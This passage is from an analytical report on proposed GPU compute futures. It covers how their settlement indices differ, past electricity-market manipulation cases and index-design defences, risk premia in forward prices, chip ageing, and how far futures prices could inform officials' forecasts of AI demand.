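Even two hours on the same chip model can differ in value, because the links between chips may be slow, the hardware may overheat, or other customers may be using the same machine (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*). The paper also reports that CME and Silicon Data first announced a standard unit equal to one H100-hour, with fixed coefficients for converting other chips into it. CME's final terms instead use plain GPU-hours of a single model. That choice was probably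 wise, since the paper's ratings for four other chips differ by 10 to 74 per cent depending on whether they are calibrated empirically or taken from datasheets.

### How far the readings differ

The unofficial guide compares Silicon Data's and Ornn's H100 indices in late May 2026, using a chart posted by Silicon Data's head of research. The two ended almost level, at $2.64 for Silicon Data and $2.63 for Ornn, but Ornn's had climbed to about $3.20 and fallen back while Silicon Data's rose gently. A contract of 730 GPU-hours that settled on the day of Ornn's peak would have paid its buyer over $400 more under Ornn's index than under Silicon Data's. An official watching Ornn's index would have seen signs of a sudden chip shortage that did not appear in Silicon Data's.

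Readings for the B200 differ more. Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). The guide has Silicon Data's B200 index rising by 24 per cent in March. The periods do not match exactly, but the Silicon Data index would have had to rise by another 70 per cent or so in April to keep pace. Three other B200 prices for April are available, two of them from Compute Desk (2026), in *What does a B300 cost?*

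| Source | What the price covers | B200, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Desk | Posted neocloud rates, April | $5.24 |
| Ornn, through Tunguz | Completed spot deals, late April | $4.95 |
| Compute Desk | Privately negotiated deals, April average | $3.82 |
| SemiAnalysis | Composite of clouds and marketplaces, entry dated April | $3.68 |

In private deals recorded by Compute Desk, buyers paid 27 per cent less than the posted rate. Some of that discount is normal for buying in bulk or committing for longer, so it does not prove that the posted rates were wrong. Compute Desk also sells transaction data and has an interest in showing that posted rates are misleading. Its figures still suggest that the market has no agreed price. The B200 and the newer B300 switched places as the more expensive chip four times in two months.

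### How much of the market an index covers

There is no reliable figure for the share of compute sold at prices an index can capture. The CFTC asked the public for one, broken down into on-demand, spot, reserved and committed capacity, with the number of firms trading in each. Its preliminary view is that private agreements account for most of the value, which implies that an index can capture only a minority. That minority is probably small, because a neocloud index also leaves out the compute that hyperscalers rent to others or use themselves. Coverage can be incomplete even among neoclouds, as CF Benchmarks' 15 providers do not include CoreWeave, one of the largest.

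Low coverage matters more when private prices diverge from public ones, as they did in early 2026. SemiAnalysis gives the middle half of prices for a one-year H100 contract as $1.50 to $2.05 in January and $2.00 to $2.70 in March, a rise of about a third. Meanwhile, its composite index fell from $2.82 to $2.80. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, which probably explains the difference. Providers had run out of on-demand capacity without raising their rates much, so customers who needed chips had to pay more for long contracts. CME's contracts would settle against on-demand rates, which are a poor measure of scarcity when nobody can rent a chip at those rates.

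### Manipulation in electricity markets

People can also move a settlement price on purpose. Electricity traders have repeatedly been accused of losing money on one set of trades to move a price that set the value of a larger position they held elsewhere.

The first major case involved the Palo Verde contract, one of the two electricity futures that NYMEX launched in 1996. In 1998 Avista Energy, the trading arm of a Washington state utility, held private options whose payouts depended on NYMEX settlement prices. NYMEX based those prices on trading in the last minutes of the day. The CFTC found that on days when the options expired, Avista's traders placed large orders in those minutes to push the settlement prices of the Palo Verde and California-Oregon border contracts in Avista's favor. Avista paid $2.1 million in 2001 without admitting or denying the findings.

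Anthony DiPlacido carried out Avista's orders as its broker on the NYMEX trading floor. The CFTC found that he had bid more than other traders were asking and sold for less than others were bidding. In 2008 it fined him $1 million and banned him from trading for 20 years. A federal appeals court upheld the manipulation finding in 2009.

The case against Barclays was much larger. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, alleged that the bank's traders bought and sold next-day power at a loss at four western hubs, including Palo Verde, between 2006 and 2008. The trades fed into daily indices, and Barclays held swaps, private contracts that settled against the same indices. FERC put the bank's gain at $34.9 million. In 2013 it ordered Barclays to give up that sum and pay a $435 million penalty, and it also fined four traders. Barclays denied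 manipulation and fought the order in court. Barclays and FERC settled in 2017 for $105 million, so no court decided whether the trades were manipulation.

A grid operator's price is about as good a settlement price as any commodity has, but FERC believed that a trader had moved such prices. Its investigators concluded that in 2007 and 2008 Constellation Energy's trading arm made loss-making trades in the day-ahead auctions of the New York grid operator and its neighbours, to benefit financial contracts that settled on the auction prices. In 2012 the trading arm agreed to pay $245 million (a $135 million penalty and $110 million in profits) without admitting or denying the findings.

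During California's energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, Enron and others filed false schedules with the grid operator, collected payments for relieving congestion that did not exist, and sent power out of the state and back to escape a price cap. These schemes mostly took money directly from the power system. Gas traders, meanwhile, reported invented deals to trade publications that compiled price indices. The CFTC settled with El Paso and Williams over such reports for $20 million each in 2003. False reporting is the more relevant warning for compute, because an index that relies on surveys is exposed to it and a false report costs almost nothing to make.

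### When moving an index pays

Barclays' swaps settled against an average of trades, and a simple model shows when a trader can profit from moving such an average. Suppose the index is the volume-weighted average price of all GPU-hours sold during a settlement window, and the total volume is V. A trader holds futures on Q GPU-hours and profits if the index rises. The trader buys a share s of the volume and overpays by p dollars per GPU-hour.

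- The index rises by s × p.
- The overpayment costs the trader s × V × p.
- The futures gain Q × s × p.

The scheme is profitable whenever Q is larger than V. The share and the overpayment cancel out when comparing the gain with the cost, so they affect only how much money the trader makes.

In an invented example, V is 1 million GPU-hours and the trader holds 10,000 of CME's contracts, so Q is 7.3 million GPU-hours. The trader buys 20 per cent of the volume and overpays by $0.50 an hour. The overpayment costs $100,000 and raises the index by $0.10. The futures gain $730,000, so the trader makes a profit of $630,000.

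The example assumes that the trader can use the 200,000 GPU-hours or resell them at the market price. If the market price is $2.50 and the hours go to waste, the trader loses the full $3.00 an hour, or $600,000, and still comes out $130,000 ahead. A trader might also spend less by selling compute to a friendly company at an inflated price and getting the money back later. Such a wash trade costs almost nothing, so moving the index could be profitable for a position of any size. An index maker that uses transactions therefore has to know who owns the buyer and the seller.

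The threat of punishment can also deter manipulation. A fine of $2.1 million, the amount Avista paid, would cancel the expected profit in the example only if the chance of being caught were above 30 per cent.

*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), which designs a market for the output of AI models, argues that a wash trade in one part of a market cannot move an index weighted across the market's whole volume, and that the distortions prosecuted in electricity markets depended on isolated settlement points. In the model, a broader index has a larger V. This argument is sound for a market that runs all its trades through one system, as the paper proposes. But today's compute indices cover only part of a fragmented market, and V for a single chip model on a single day may be small.

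### What better index design can do

A volume-weighted median limits how far a trader can move an index by overpaying. If honest sellers charge prices spread evenly between $2.90 and $3.10, and a trader buys 20 per cent of the volume at a higher price, the median rises from $3.00 to about $3.03, however much the trader overpays. But this protection depends on honest prices being close together. If they are spread evenly between $2 and $4, buying 20 per cent of the volume at $3.50 raises the median to $3.25, while an average would rise by only ten cents. Compute prices vary widely, so a median could be a weaker choice than an average.

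Trimming discards the highest and lowest prices before averaging. If the index maker drops the top and bottom tenths of the volume and all other prices are equal, a trader who buys less than a tenth of the volume at an inflated price does not move the index. The trader in the main example buys 20 per cent of the volume, so trimming removes half of the inflated trades. The rest still raise the index by about six cents, and the trader gains $456,000 at a cost of $100,000.

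A longer window helps more. If the index averaged all trades over a month of 21 business days, V would be 21 million GPU-hours, and the trader would need almost 29,000 contracts to profit. But exchanges often take a simple average of daily values, which gives quiet days as much influence as busy ones. The trader with 10,000 contracts could then still profit on any day when the index covers less than about 348,000 GPU-hours.

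Position limits cap Q. In the one-day example, a limit of 1,369 contracts would keep any trader's position just below V and remove the profit. But an exchange's limit applies only to its own contracts, and the traders at Avista and Barclays were trying to make money on positions held elsewhere. A compute trader might hold a rival exchange's futures on the same index, a private swap, or shares in a neocloud. The CFTC has asked how to estimate the supply of compute that could be delivered, which is the usual starting point for setting position limits.

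CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the last trading day as the last business day of the contract month. It does not state a position limit, and the formula for the final settlement price is still missing. The limit and the formula would strongly affect how easily someone could profit from moving the index.

### The special weakness of posted rates

The break-even rule assumes that a trader must buy compute to move the index. If the index uses posted rates, a manipulator may not have to buy anything. A provider can change its advertised price, and its only cost while the false price is posted is the business it loses if that price is too high or the revenue it gives up if it is too low.

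Under CF Benchmarks' draft rules, a single provider could move the index by about 8 per cent. Suppose every provider charges $2.60 and one of them holds the maximum 25 per cent of the weight. If it raises its rate by 32 per cent, just under the level at which the rules would drop it, the index rises by 8 per cent, or about 21 cents. If the provider had bought futures for 7.3 million GPU-hours that settled on that hour's value, it would gain about $1.5 million. A provider below the cap could add to its weight beforehand by listing more machines, since each quote counts equally until the cap applies. CF Benchmarks makes this harder by removing duplicates and accepting marketplace listings only from verified machines.

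A provider could also move an index by withdrawing listings. Wong (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, took asking prices from Vast.ai, a GPU marketplace that is among CF Benchmarks' sources, and calculated a daily median for each of five chip models. Wong then hid about a fifth of the prices, mostly from the cheaper groups of machines, which gave the median an average error of roughly 8 per cent on days with enough data left to publish. Hiding the same share at random gave an error of about 5 per cent. Wong was studying gaps in data collection, but a provider who pulled its cheapest machines from the market would have a similar effect. Carrying forward the last known price for each missing group reduced the error to under 1 per cent, so index makers have a simple remedy for short gaps.

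Prices in small marketplaces can also move without anyone trying to manipulate them. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found that miners of a cryptocurrency called Pearl took up about 740 of the roughly 2,000 cheaper machines on Vast.ai. The median price of the cheaper machines rose by 38 per cent, to roughly 21 cents an hour. Prices of data-centre chips such as the H100, which miners used less, rose by 15 per cent over the same period, so the paper attributes the other 23 percentage points to mining. Renting 740 machines at 21 cents an hour costs less than $4,000 a day. Renting as many H100s would cost more than ten times as much, but still little compared with the gains in the futures example.

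### The regulator's test and the index makers' answers

By law, a futures contract must not be readily susceptible to manipulation. Under the CFTC's guidance, a cash-settled contract needs a settlement price that is reliable, acceptable to the trade, publicly available and timely to meet this requirement. The price must come from a cash market that is liquid enough and not itself easy to manipulate. The exchange must explain in its rules how it calculates the final price.

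Most of this is difficult for compute, as the CFTC's questions reflect. The agency asks whether any existing price series would pass, and what it should do if none does. It asks what would stop a provider from changing a posted rate, moving capacity to or from a venue that feeds the index, or refusing to trade while the index maker is collecting prices. It is also concerned that the firms supplying the capacity and the data are the ones best placed to influence the price. One possible answer is to require the exchange to have an information-sharing agreement with every provider and venue behind its index, but that could be a heavy burden for an index built on tens of thousands of listings.

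金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, reported on 11 November that the CFTC had decided to extend its review of compute futures by at least 60 days, which would delay the start of trading until early 2027 at the earliest. The agency was mainly worried that rental prices were opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them.

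The index makers guard against manipulation in different ways. Silicon Data relies on breadth, because a false listing matters less among tens of thousands. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, described extra review as normal for a new derivatives market, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). Ornn relies on completed deals, and Lai reported that it asked the CFTC, in its response to the agency, to keep the established protections against manipulation and distorted settlement. Compute Desk says its index follows international principles for financial benchmarks, according to Li and colleagues. Using completed deals makes an index harder to distort with false rates, because paying a false rate costs more than posting one. But a thin set of deals is easier to swing than a broad set of listings. An index that combined the two, with a month-long window and a published count of deals, would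 probably be safer than any of the present ones.

Silicon Data's investors create a further conflict of interest. WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* names a second trading firm, Jump Trading, as a backer alongside DRW. Both firms would be likely to trade compute futures. There is no evidence that either has influenced the index, but a trader who learned of its value or a change in its method early could profit without manipulating anything. The usual safeguards are a strict separation between the index staff and the investors, and an outside audit.

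### What a bad settlement price would do to a forecast

Deliberate manipulation would mostly affect the contract that is about to expire. A trader who overpays for compute in October to profit on October futures has no reason to keep overpaying in November. Manipulation would therefore have little direct effect on the prices an official would use to look eighteen months ahead. The indirect damage could be greater, because hedgers who lose money to a distorted settlement price tend to leave the market, and contracts for later months depend on them most.

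A real shortage should raise the prices of contracts for the next few months as well as the expiring one, and should show up in rival indices and private deals. A manipulated price is more likely to jump during the settlement window and fall back soon afterwards. An official could also compare the number of open contracts with the volume behind the index, because manipulation is profitable only when one trader's position is large relative to that volume. Regulators can see individual traders' positions, while the public sees only totals.

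A steady bias is harder to detect because it causes no sudden jump or reversal. If neoclouds keep their posted rates fixed and ration chips by waiting list, futures for every date will accurately forecast an index that understates demand. The best check is to compare the index with private transaction prices and with the number of chips available to rent. Index makers could make this easier by publishing the number of providers and GPU-hours that each daily value covers.

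## How far a futures price predicts later prices

Even if a compute contract trades heavily and settles against a sound index, its price for a month next year may differ from the rent traders expect in that month. The size and direction of the gap depend on whether people can store the good and on who wants protection from price changes. The chip behind a compute contract also ages.

### Gold and oil

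Suppose an ounce of gold costs $4,000 and a dealer can borrow at 4 per cent a year. The dealer borrows $4,000, buys an ounce and sells a 12-month futures contract on the same day. A year later the dealer delivers the gold and repays $4,160. If the futures price were $4,400, the dealer would make $240 without risk, less a small vault fee, and other dealers would copy the trade until their selling pushed the futures price down to about $4,160. If the futures price were $4,000, owners of gold would sell it, earn $160 in interest and buy it back through the contract, which would push the futures price up.

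For any good that people can store, the same reasoning gives

F = S × (1 + r + c − y)

where F is the futures price, S is today's spot price, r is the interest rate until delivery and c is the cost of storage as a share of the price. The last term, y, is the convenience yield, the benefit of having the good at hand. For gold, c and y are tiny, so the futures price is today's price plus interest. Anyone who expects gold to cost more next year can buy it now and wait. That opinion therefore raises today's price, and the futures price has almost nothing to add.

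Oil is harder to store, and refiners will pay to have barrels at hand because a refinery without crude has to stop. When tanks are nearly empty, y is large and the futures price can fall well below the spot price, so it may help predict later prices. In practice, the gain in accuracy has been small. Alquist and Kilian (2010), in *What do we learn from the price of crude oil futures?*, found that futures prices did not beat a no-change forecast, which assumes that the price will stay where it is today. Fama and French (1987), in *Commodity Futures Prices*, tested 21 commodities and found evidence of forecasting power in 10. The evidence appeared in goods that are costly to store, such as eggs and live hogs, but not in precious metals.

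### Why compute is different

Because nobody can store GPU-hours or, for most purposes, electricity, the gold dealer's trade is impossible with either. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) concludes that theories of storage cannot explain electricity forward prices, and that most empirical work relies on the hedging needs of buyers and sellers. The futures price is then

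F = E[S] + premium

where E[S] is the spot price that traders expect at delivery. If buyers are more anxious for protection than sellers, they bid the futures price above E[S] and the premium is positive. They lose a little on average, and whoever sells to them earns it for taking the risk. If sellers are more anxious, the premium is negative and the sellers pay.

People can store the chips themselves, however. Xing reports that the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage and set off speculative hoarding. A chip's owner owns all the hours it will run, so if futures for the next 36 months added up to far more than the cost of buying and running a chip, traders could buy chips and sell the futures. This loosely limits how high the forward curve can go as a whole, but it does little to determine the price for any single month.

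### Bessembinder and Lemmon's model

Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, worked out when the premium should be positive and when it should be negative. In their model, generators' cost of producing one more unit rises with output, and retailers buy wholesale power and sell it to households at a fixed price. Demand is uncertain, retailers must meet all of it, and there are no outside speculators. The spot price equals the cost of the last unit needed, so it rises with demand. Each firm dislikes swings in profit and picks the forward position that best balances expected profit against those swings. The forward price is the one at which the amount some firms want to sell equals the amount others want to buy.

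In the simplest version, where the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to output, the result is

F − E[S] = k × [½M − (R − E[S]) × V]

R is the fixed retail price and V is the variance of the spot price. M, the average cubed deviation from the expected price, measures skewness and is large when the price occasionally spikes far above normal. The number k is positive and grows with the firms' dislike of risk.

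Variance lowers the premium as long as the retail price is above the expected wholesale price. When the wholesale price rises moderately, the industry as a whole earns more, because it sells more units at a retail price that still exceeds their cost. On balance, firms therefore want to sell futures to steady their income, which pushes the futures price below E[S]. Skewness raises the premium. When the wholesale price jumps above the retail price, retailers lose money on every unit and have to buy more units than usual, so they are eager to buy futures as protection.

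In an invented example, the expected price is $40 per megawatt-hour, the retail price is $60 and k is 0.0002. If the spot price is equally likely to be $30 or $50, V is 100, M is zero and the premium is minus $0.40. If instead the spot price has a 90 per cent chance of being $30 and a 10 per cent chance of being $130, the expected price is still $40, but V is 900, M is 72,000 and the premium is plus $3.60. The futures prices are therefore $39.60 and $43.60, and a trader who read them as forecasts would expect the price to be 10 per cent higher in the second case, although the expected price is the same in both.

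High and uncertain demand pushes futures prices above the expected later price. Costs climb steeply near the limit of capacity, so a surge in demand raises the price much more than an equal drop lowers it. In early evidence, Bessembinder and Lemmon found that the premium in forward power prices was greatest in summer.

The model leaves out outside speculators, who would compete for a large premium and shrink it, and large sellers, who can enlarge it. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* cites work on California and Spain in which market power or strategic behaviour contributed to the premium.

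### What electricity prices have shown

Longstaff and Wang (2004), in *Electricity Forward Prices*, tested these ideas on prices from PJM. The grid operator sets a price for each hour one day ahead and another in real time, so the day-ahead price is in effect a one-day forward price. They compared the two for every hour of the day from June 2000 to November 2002 and found significant premiums that varied systematically through the day. The premiums were related to measures of risk, including the size of unexpected changes in demand, prices and revenues. They concluded that risk-averse firms were setting forward prices rationally.

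Haugom and Ullrich (2012), in *Market efficiency and risk premia in short-term forward prices*, repeated the test with later PJM data. Day-ahead prices had moved closer to being unbiased forecasts, which are neither too high nor too low on average. The estimated effects of variance and skewness varied with the period, even in sign. This makes the model less useful for correcting prices, since a forecaster could not safely have subtracted a premium measured in 2002 from a price in 2010.

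An official who wants to know about AI in eighteen months needs evidence on contracts much longer than one day, and that evidence is less favourable. Botterud, Kristiansen and Ilic (2010) studied 11 years of prices at Nord Pool and found that weekly futures tended to be higher than the spot prices that followed, so buyers lost on average. In *Price formation in electricity forward markets and the relevance of systematic forecast errors*, Redl, Haas and colleagues (2009) found that past spot prices influenced long-term contracts at Nord Pool and the German exchange EEX, which made the contracts biased forecasts. If compute traders behave similarly, a sudden shortage would also raise the futures price for next year, even if new data centres were due to end the shortage by then.

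*The Price of Power* gives reason for particular caution about young markets. It found that the risk premium was a large part of forward power prices while the US wholesale market was immature. In some years, forward prices for the mild months between the summer and winter peaks were too low, which fits a premium that changes sign with demand.

Researchers can observe the futures price and the later spot price, but not the spot price that traders expected. *Pricing and Semi-static Hedging of Green Pay-as-produced Power Purchase Agreements* (2026), for instance, subtracts the average spot price for each delivery month from the last German futures price before that month. It cautions against reading the difference as a risk premium under any particular pricing model. An unexpectedly cold winter would make futures look too cheap even if the premium were zero, and averaging out such surprises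 takes many years of data.

### The premium on compute

Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* places compute between data centre builders and the companies that run models, much as the electricity model places wholesale power between generators and retailers. It cites both Bessembinder and Lemmon's model and Longstaff and Wang's study. Bandi's estimate of the value of installed compute shows how much risk firms might want to hedge, but not whether the builders or the companies running models would be more eager to do so.

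A company that sells AI subscriptions at a flat monthly fee and rents chips by the hour is in the electricity retailer's position. Its customers' use and chip rents rise together, while its own prices stay fixed. It can reduce this risk more easily than the retailer can, because it may limit how much each customer uses. Neoclouds are in the generators' position, but they borrow to buy chips, and their lenders care about rents several years ahead.

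Augment, a marketplace for shares in private companies, takes a similar view. Its article *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different* places the risk with start-ups that rent compute by the hour and neoclouds that finance hardware, neither of which can easily make large trades.

These positions suggest that the premium depends on how far ahead a contract settles. Renters who fear a shortage may push futures for the next few months above the expected rent. Two or three years out, neoclouds and their lenders would be selling and few renters would be buying, so futures would probably be below the expected rent. An official who read those prices as forecasts would then tend to underestimate the rents that traders expect. This is a guess from the structure of the market, and a few large speculators could make it wrong.

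Measuring the premium will take a long time. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), a preprint on pricing reserved compute, puts H100 rent volatility at about 35 per cent a year. If 12-month futures miss the later rent by that much in a typical year, a researcher would need about 49 separate yearly forecasts to distinguish a 10 per cent premium from zero at the usual level of confidence. Contracts on different chips would add little evidence, since their rents tend to move together.

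A model could estimate the premium sooner. *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets* (2026) builds on Bessembinder and Lemmon's result, forecasting the variance of spot prices from recent data and using that forecast to predict the premium. Index makers already have enough daily compute prices to try this, but the unstable PJM estimates are a reason to distrust the predictions.

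### The ageing chip

A forward curve for one chip model should slope down even when traders expect demand for AI to boom, because newer chips make the old one less attractive to rent.

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* assumes that a chip's rent drifts down at 25 per cent a year once a successor ships. It assumes the rate slows to 20 per cent about 30 months later, when the successor has become the mainstream chip, and eventually to between 10 and 15 per cent. These rates are continuously compounded, so 25 per cent means a fall of about 22 per cent over a full year, and 20 per cent means a fall of about 18 per cent.

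The preprint applies this to an H100 rented through marketplaces in late 2024, as the B200 began shipping in volume. From a spot price of $2.58, it calculates a price of $1.49 for late 2026. A contract with one named provider, here CoreWeave, is priced 12 cents lower, at $1.37, to allow for outages and the chance that the provider fails before delivery, less what a customer might recover. This deduction applies only to private deals, because CME's contracts would settle against an index and have no such provider.

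Both kinds of contract carry the risk of sudden obsolescence. If the H100 reached its next stage six months early, the price calculated in the preprint would drop by about 12 per cent. No traded instrument pays out when Nvidia's schedule changes or when a provider goes bankrupt mid-contract, so traders cannot build a hedge that would determine a single correct price. The preprint assigns no premium to unhedgeable risks, which it describes as a convention, and acknowledges that risk-averse traders would charge one. A companion preprint, *Pricing Portfolios of Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), adds that a shock to funding, data centres or regulation could bring down several providers at once. Holders of contracts from many providers would still be exposed to that risk.

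The preprint compared its method with simple benchmarks on an older chip, the A100. Each method started from a rent of $3.00 in early 2023 and forecast the rent for early 2026, when the median was $1.62.

| Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that changes as the chip ages | $1.53 | −6% |
| Constant decline at 25 per cent a year | $1.42 | −12% |
| No change | $3.00 | +85% |
| Spot price plus interest, as for gold | $3.38 | +109% |

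The gold formula was the least accurate, as expected for a good that nobody can store. The ranking of the two declining forecasts is less certain, because the test covers one chip and one date, and the preprint appeared in June 2026, when the outcome was already public. A constant rate of 20 per cent would have given about $1.65, closer to the actual price than either forecast.

The preprint's forecast for the H100 was less accurate. It put the rent at $1.49 in late 2026, but *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), published in November, uses a spot rent of $2.40. If the two figures describe the same kind of rental, a no-change forecast of $2.58 was much better. The $2.40 may instead be a neocloud rate, which the preprint found to be 13 to 36 per cent above marketplace rates. The marketplace rent would then be between $1.76 and $2.12, and the two forecasts would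 have done about equally badly. Prices for longer commitments also rose as the chip aged. According to SemiAnalysis, the rate for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, during a shortage.

### From a futures price to a forecast

Suppose, using invented prices, that an H100-hour costs $2.50 today and the 12-month futures price is $2.00. If the futures price equals the price traders expect, they expect a fall of 20 per cent. If sellers are accepting $0.20 less than the expected price to protect themselves against a fall, traders expect $2.20, a fall of 12 per cent. If buyers are paying $0.20 more than the expected price to protect themselves against a rise, traders expect $1.80, a fall of 28 per cent.

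The official also has to remove the part of the fall caused by age. At the preprint's faster rate, age alone would lower the rent from $2.50 to $1.95 over the year, and at the slower rate to $2.05. The last two columns compare the expected rent with those levels.

| Premium in the futures price | Expected rent in 12 months | Change from today | Against faster ageing ($1.95) | Against slower ageing ($2.05) |
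|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$0.20 | $2.20 | −12% | +13% | +7% |
| None | $2.00 | −20% | +3% | −2% |
| +$0.20 | $1.80 | −28% | −8% | −12% |

The same futures price could reflect a market that is tighter than ageing alone would produce or one that is much looser. The ageing rates are also rough. According to the preprint, oversupply caused much of the fall in H100 rents in its sample, so a rate fitted to past rents would mix the effect of age with the effect of the balance of supply and demand, which the official is trying to isolate.

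Changes in the price for one fixed month are easier to interpret than the slope of the curve. If the December 2027 contract rises from $2.00 to $2.20 within a week, neither the expected effect of the chip's age nor an unchanged premium can explain the rise, because both prices include them. The rise may reflect higher expected demand, but Nvidia may instead have delayed a successor, which would make the old chip worth more, or a large renter may have bought protection and raised the premium. Comparing the H100 and B200 contracts helps identify a delay, because a delay to the chip after the B200 should raise the B200 price most, whereas a general surge in demand should raise both.

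### The curves on sale today

Companies already publish forward curves for GPU rents. In 2026, Silicon Data launched the longest, which reaches 36 months ahead and is modelled from current rental data. SiliconANGLE (2026) presented it as help for companies that cannot tell what compute will cost them in 18 or 36 months. The model produces two series. One gives the cost of locking in a chip for a given period. The other gives implied forward rates, which the company describes as "market expectations for future GPU on-demand rental price", according to SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve*.

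Suppose a provider charges $2.40 an hour for a one-year contract and $2.20 for a two-year contract. Ignoring interest, the implied forward rate for the second year is $2.00, since that brings the two-year average down to $2.20. But nobody has traded the second year separately, and the $2.00 also reflects guaranteed access to the chips, the risk that the provider will fail, and any premium the two sides agreed on. Treating it as the expected price for the second year assumes that these effects cancel out.

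Silicon Data's early results suggest that compute futures prices may not predict later prices. It found that long contracts were not much cheaper than on-demand rental. For a chip that loses around a fifth of its value each year, a long contract should be clearly cheaper unless buyers expected the shortage to last or were paying extra to be sure of getting chips. The price curve doesn't show which explanation is right.

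Kalshi's forward curves come from trades. According to Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves*, the exchange derives them from its own contracts on weekly and monthly chip prices. It launched the curves for the B200, H200 and A100 in July 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Kalshi launches GPU compute forward curves to support AI risk management*, noted that they could also serve as reference prices for private deals. Of the two chips in CME's plans, only the B200 has a Kalshi curve.

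An event contract that pays $1 if the B200 price ends the month above $4 and trades at 70 cents implies roughly a 70 per cent chance of that outcome. Prices at several thresholds together give the average and the shape of the whole distribution, including how likely traders think a spike is. Bessembinder and Lemmon's formula uses the skewness of this distribution, so these contracts could help an official judge whether fear of a shortage is inflating the futures price. However, the implied chances also include a premium, because people buy event contracts for protection too.

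If CME's contracts start trading, trades will probably set the prices for heavily traded contract months on the 36-month curve, and estimates will fill in the rest. If those estimates draw on Silicon Data's modelled curve, the later part of the futures curve will reproduce it. An official can check which prices come from trades by looking at the volume for each contract month, which exchanges publish alongside the price.

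## What traders know about AI, and what other markets have shown

Even a futures price with no risk premium is useful to officials only if people who know something about the future of AI trade on what they know.

### How trading gathers scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for learning from prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of what matters in an economy exists only as scattered facts that different people hold, such as a machine standing idle or a customer about to leave. Nobody could collect all these facts, but people act on the ones they have, and prices change as a result. In Hayek's example, when a new use for tin appears or a tin mine closes, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

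Knowledge about compute is scattered. According to 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026), a Chinese report on CME's launch plans, Silicon Data's Carmen Li said that two companies could pay very different prices for identical GPU time and have no way to tell which had the better deal. A public price would help both. But officials would also need to know why the price rose, which Hayek's manufacturers did not.

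*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) identifies a limit to Hayek's argument. People pay for research because they expect to trade at a price that doesn't yet reflect what they have learned. If prices always reflected everything, research would earn nothing, so nobody would do it and prices would have no research to reflect. In the paper's model, some traders pay for information and others don't, and the price reveals only part of what the informed traders know because random changes in supply hide the rest. In a futures market, much of this hiding comes from hedgers, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to any forecast and give informed traders somebody to trade with.

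The size of a market therefore limits how much research its traders can pay for. Suppose a trading firm spends $50,000 to learn that B200 rents in a certain month will be ten cents an hour above the futures price. It would earn $73 on each of CME's contracts, so it would need to buy about 685 of them, without moving the price much, to recover the cost. A market that only just met the open-interest threshold for survival would have about 139 contracts in each month, too few for the firm to recover its $50,000.

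Richard Roll's *Orange Juice and Weather* (1984) describes the best-known success. Growers in central Florida produced nearly all the oranges for US frozen concentrate, and a hard freeze could ruin much of the crop, so orange juice futures prices should have depended heavily on a few cold nights there. Roll compared price changes between 1975 and 1981 with the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts for the area. The price changes helped predict the errors in those forecasts. After a price rise, the night tended to be colder than forecast, so traders collectively had information that the official forecasts lacked.

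Roll also found that surprises in the weather explained only a small part of the movement in prices, and other news explained even less. In *Do Asset Prices Reflect Fundamentals?* (2007), Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues explained more of it by concentrating on temperatures near freezing, because a mild night that is slightly colder than expected doesn't harm orange trees. Fewer than 5 per cent of winter days were that cold, but they had about two-thirds of the winter's price variation, and temperature explained roughly half of the price movement on those days.

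Compute prices may behave the same way, with long stretches of movement that nobody can explain and a few informative days. But anyone could measure the temperature in an orange grove, while a small number of companies hold the best information about AI demand.

### Who knows, and whether they would trade

| | What they learn before the public | What higher rents do to them |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | How good the next model is, and how much compute it will need | Raise the cost of whatever they rent on demand |
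| Hyperscalers | Customers' reservations and their own building plans | Raise income from renting out chips |
| Chip makers | Orders, delivery dates and the timing of the next chip | Raise demand for chips |
| Neoclouds | Occupancy, renewals and waiting lists | Raise income |
| Lenders | Borrowers' contracts and payment records | Make loans safer |

Neoclouds and lenders have the clearest reasons to trade. 金融界 notes that lenders have financed large numbers of GPUs and could use futures to hedge against a fall in the value of the chips they hold as collateral. However, a neocloud that sells futures because its lender requires it would sell regardless of where it expected GPU rents to go, so the sale would reveal little about its expectations. Its private knowledge would affect the price only when it chose to hedge more or less than usual.

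The AI laboratories probably know most about coming demand and have the least reason to trade. They own or reserve most of their compute, so an on-demand index has little effect on their costs. They could speculate, but a position in a million GPU-hours, or about 1,370 contracts, would earn only $500,000 if rents rose by 50 cents an hour. That is too little to justify revealing to competitors that a big training run is coming. Other traders would notice an order of that size in a young market and raise their prices before the laboratory had finished buying. The CFTC publishes the positions of each broad type of trader every week, without names, but in a market with few large renters it might be easy to guess whose position had grown.

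A laboratory that expects a chip shortage also has a better option than buying futures. It can reserve chips privately, which secures both the hardware and the price. Those reservations leave fewer chips for everyone else, so they would still raise the rental index, but later, and outsiders could easily attribute the rise to something else.

The informed traders in compute futures would therefore mostly be outsiders: hedge funds, commodity trading firms and the research companies that sell to them. They can count data centres under construction, talk to suppliers and follow rental listings. This research may well produce better forecasts of chip supply than of the next model's abilities.

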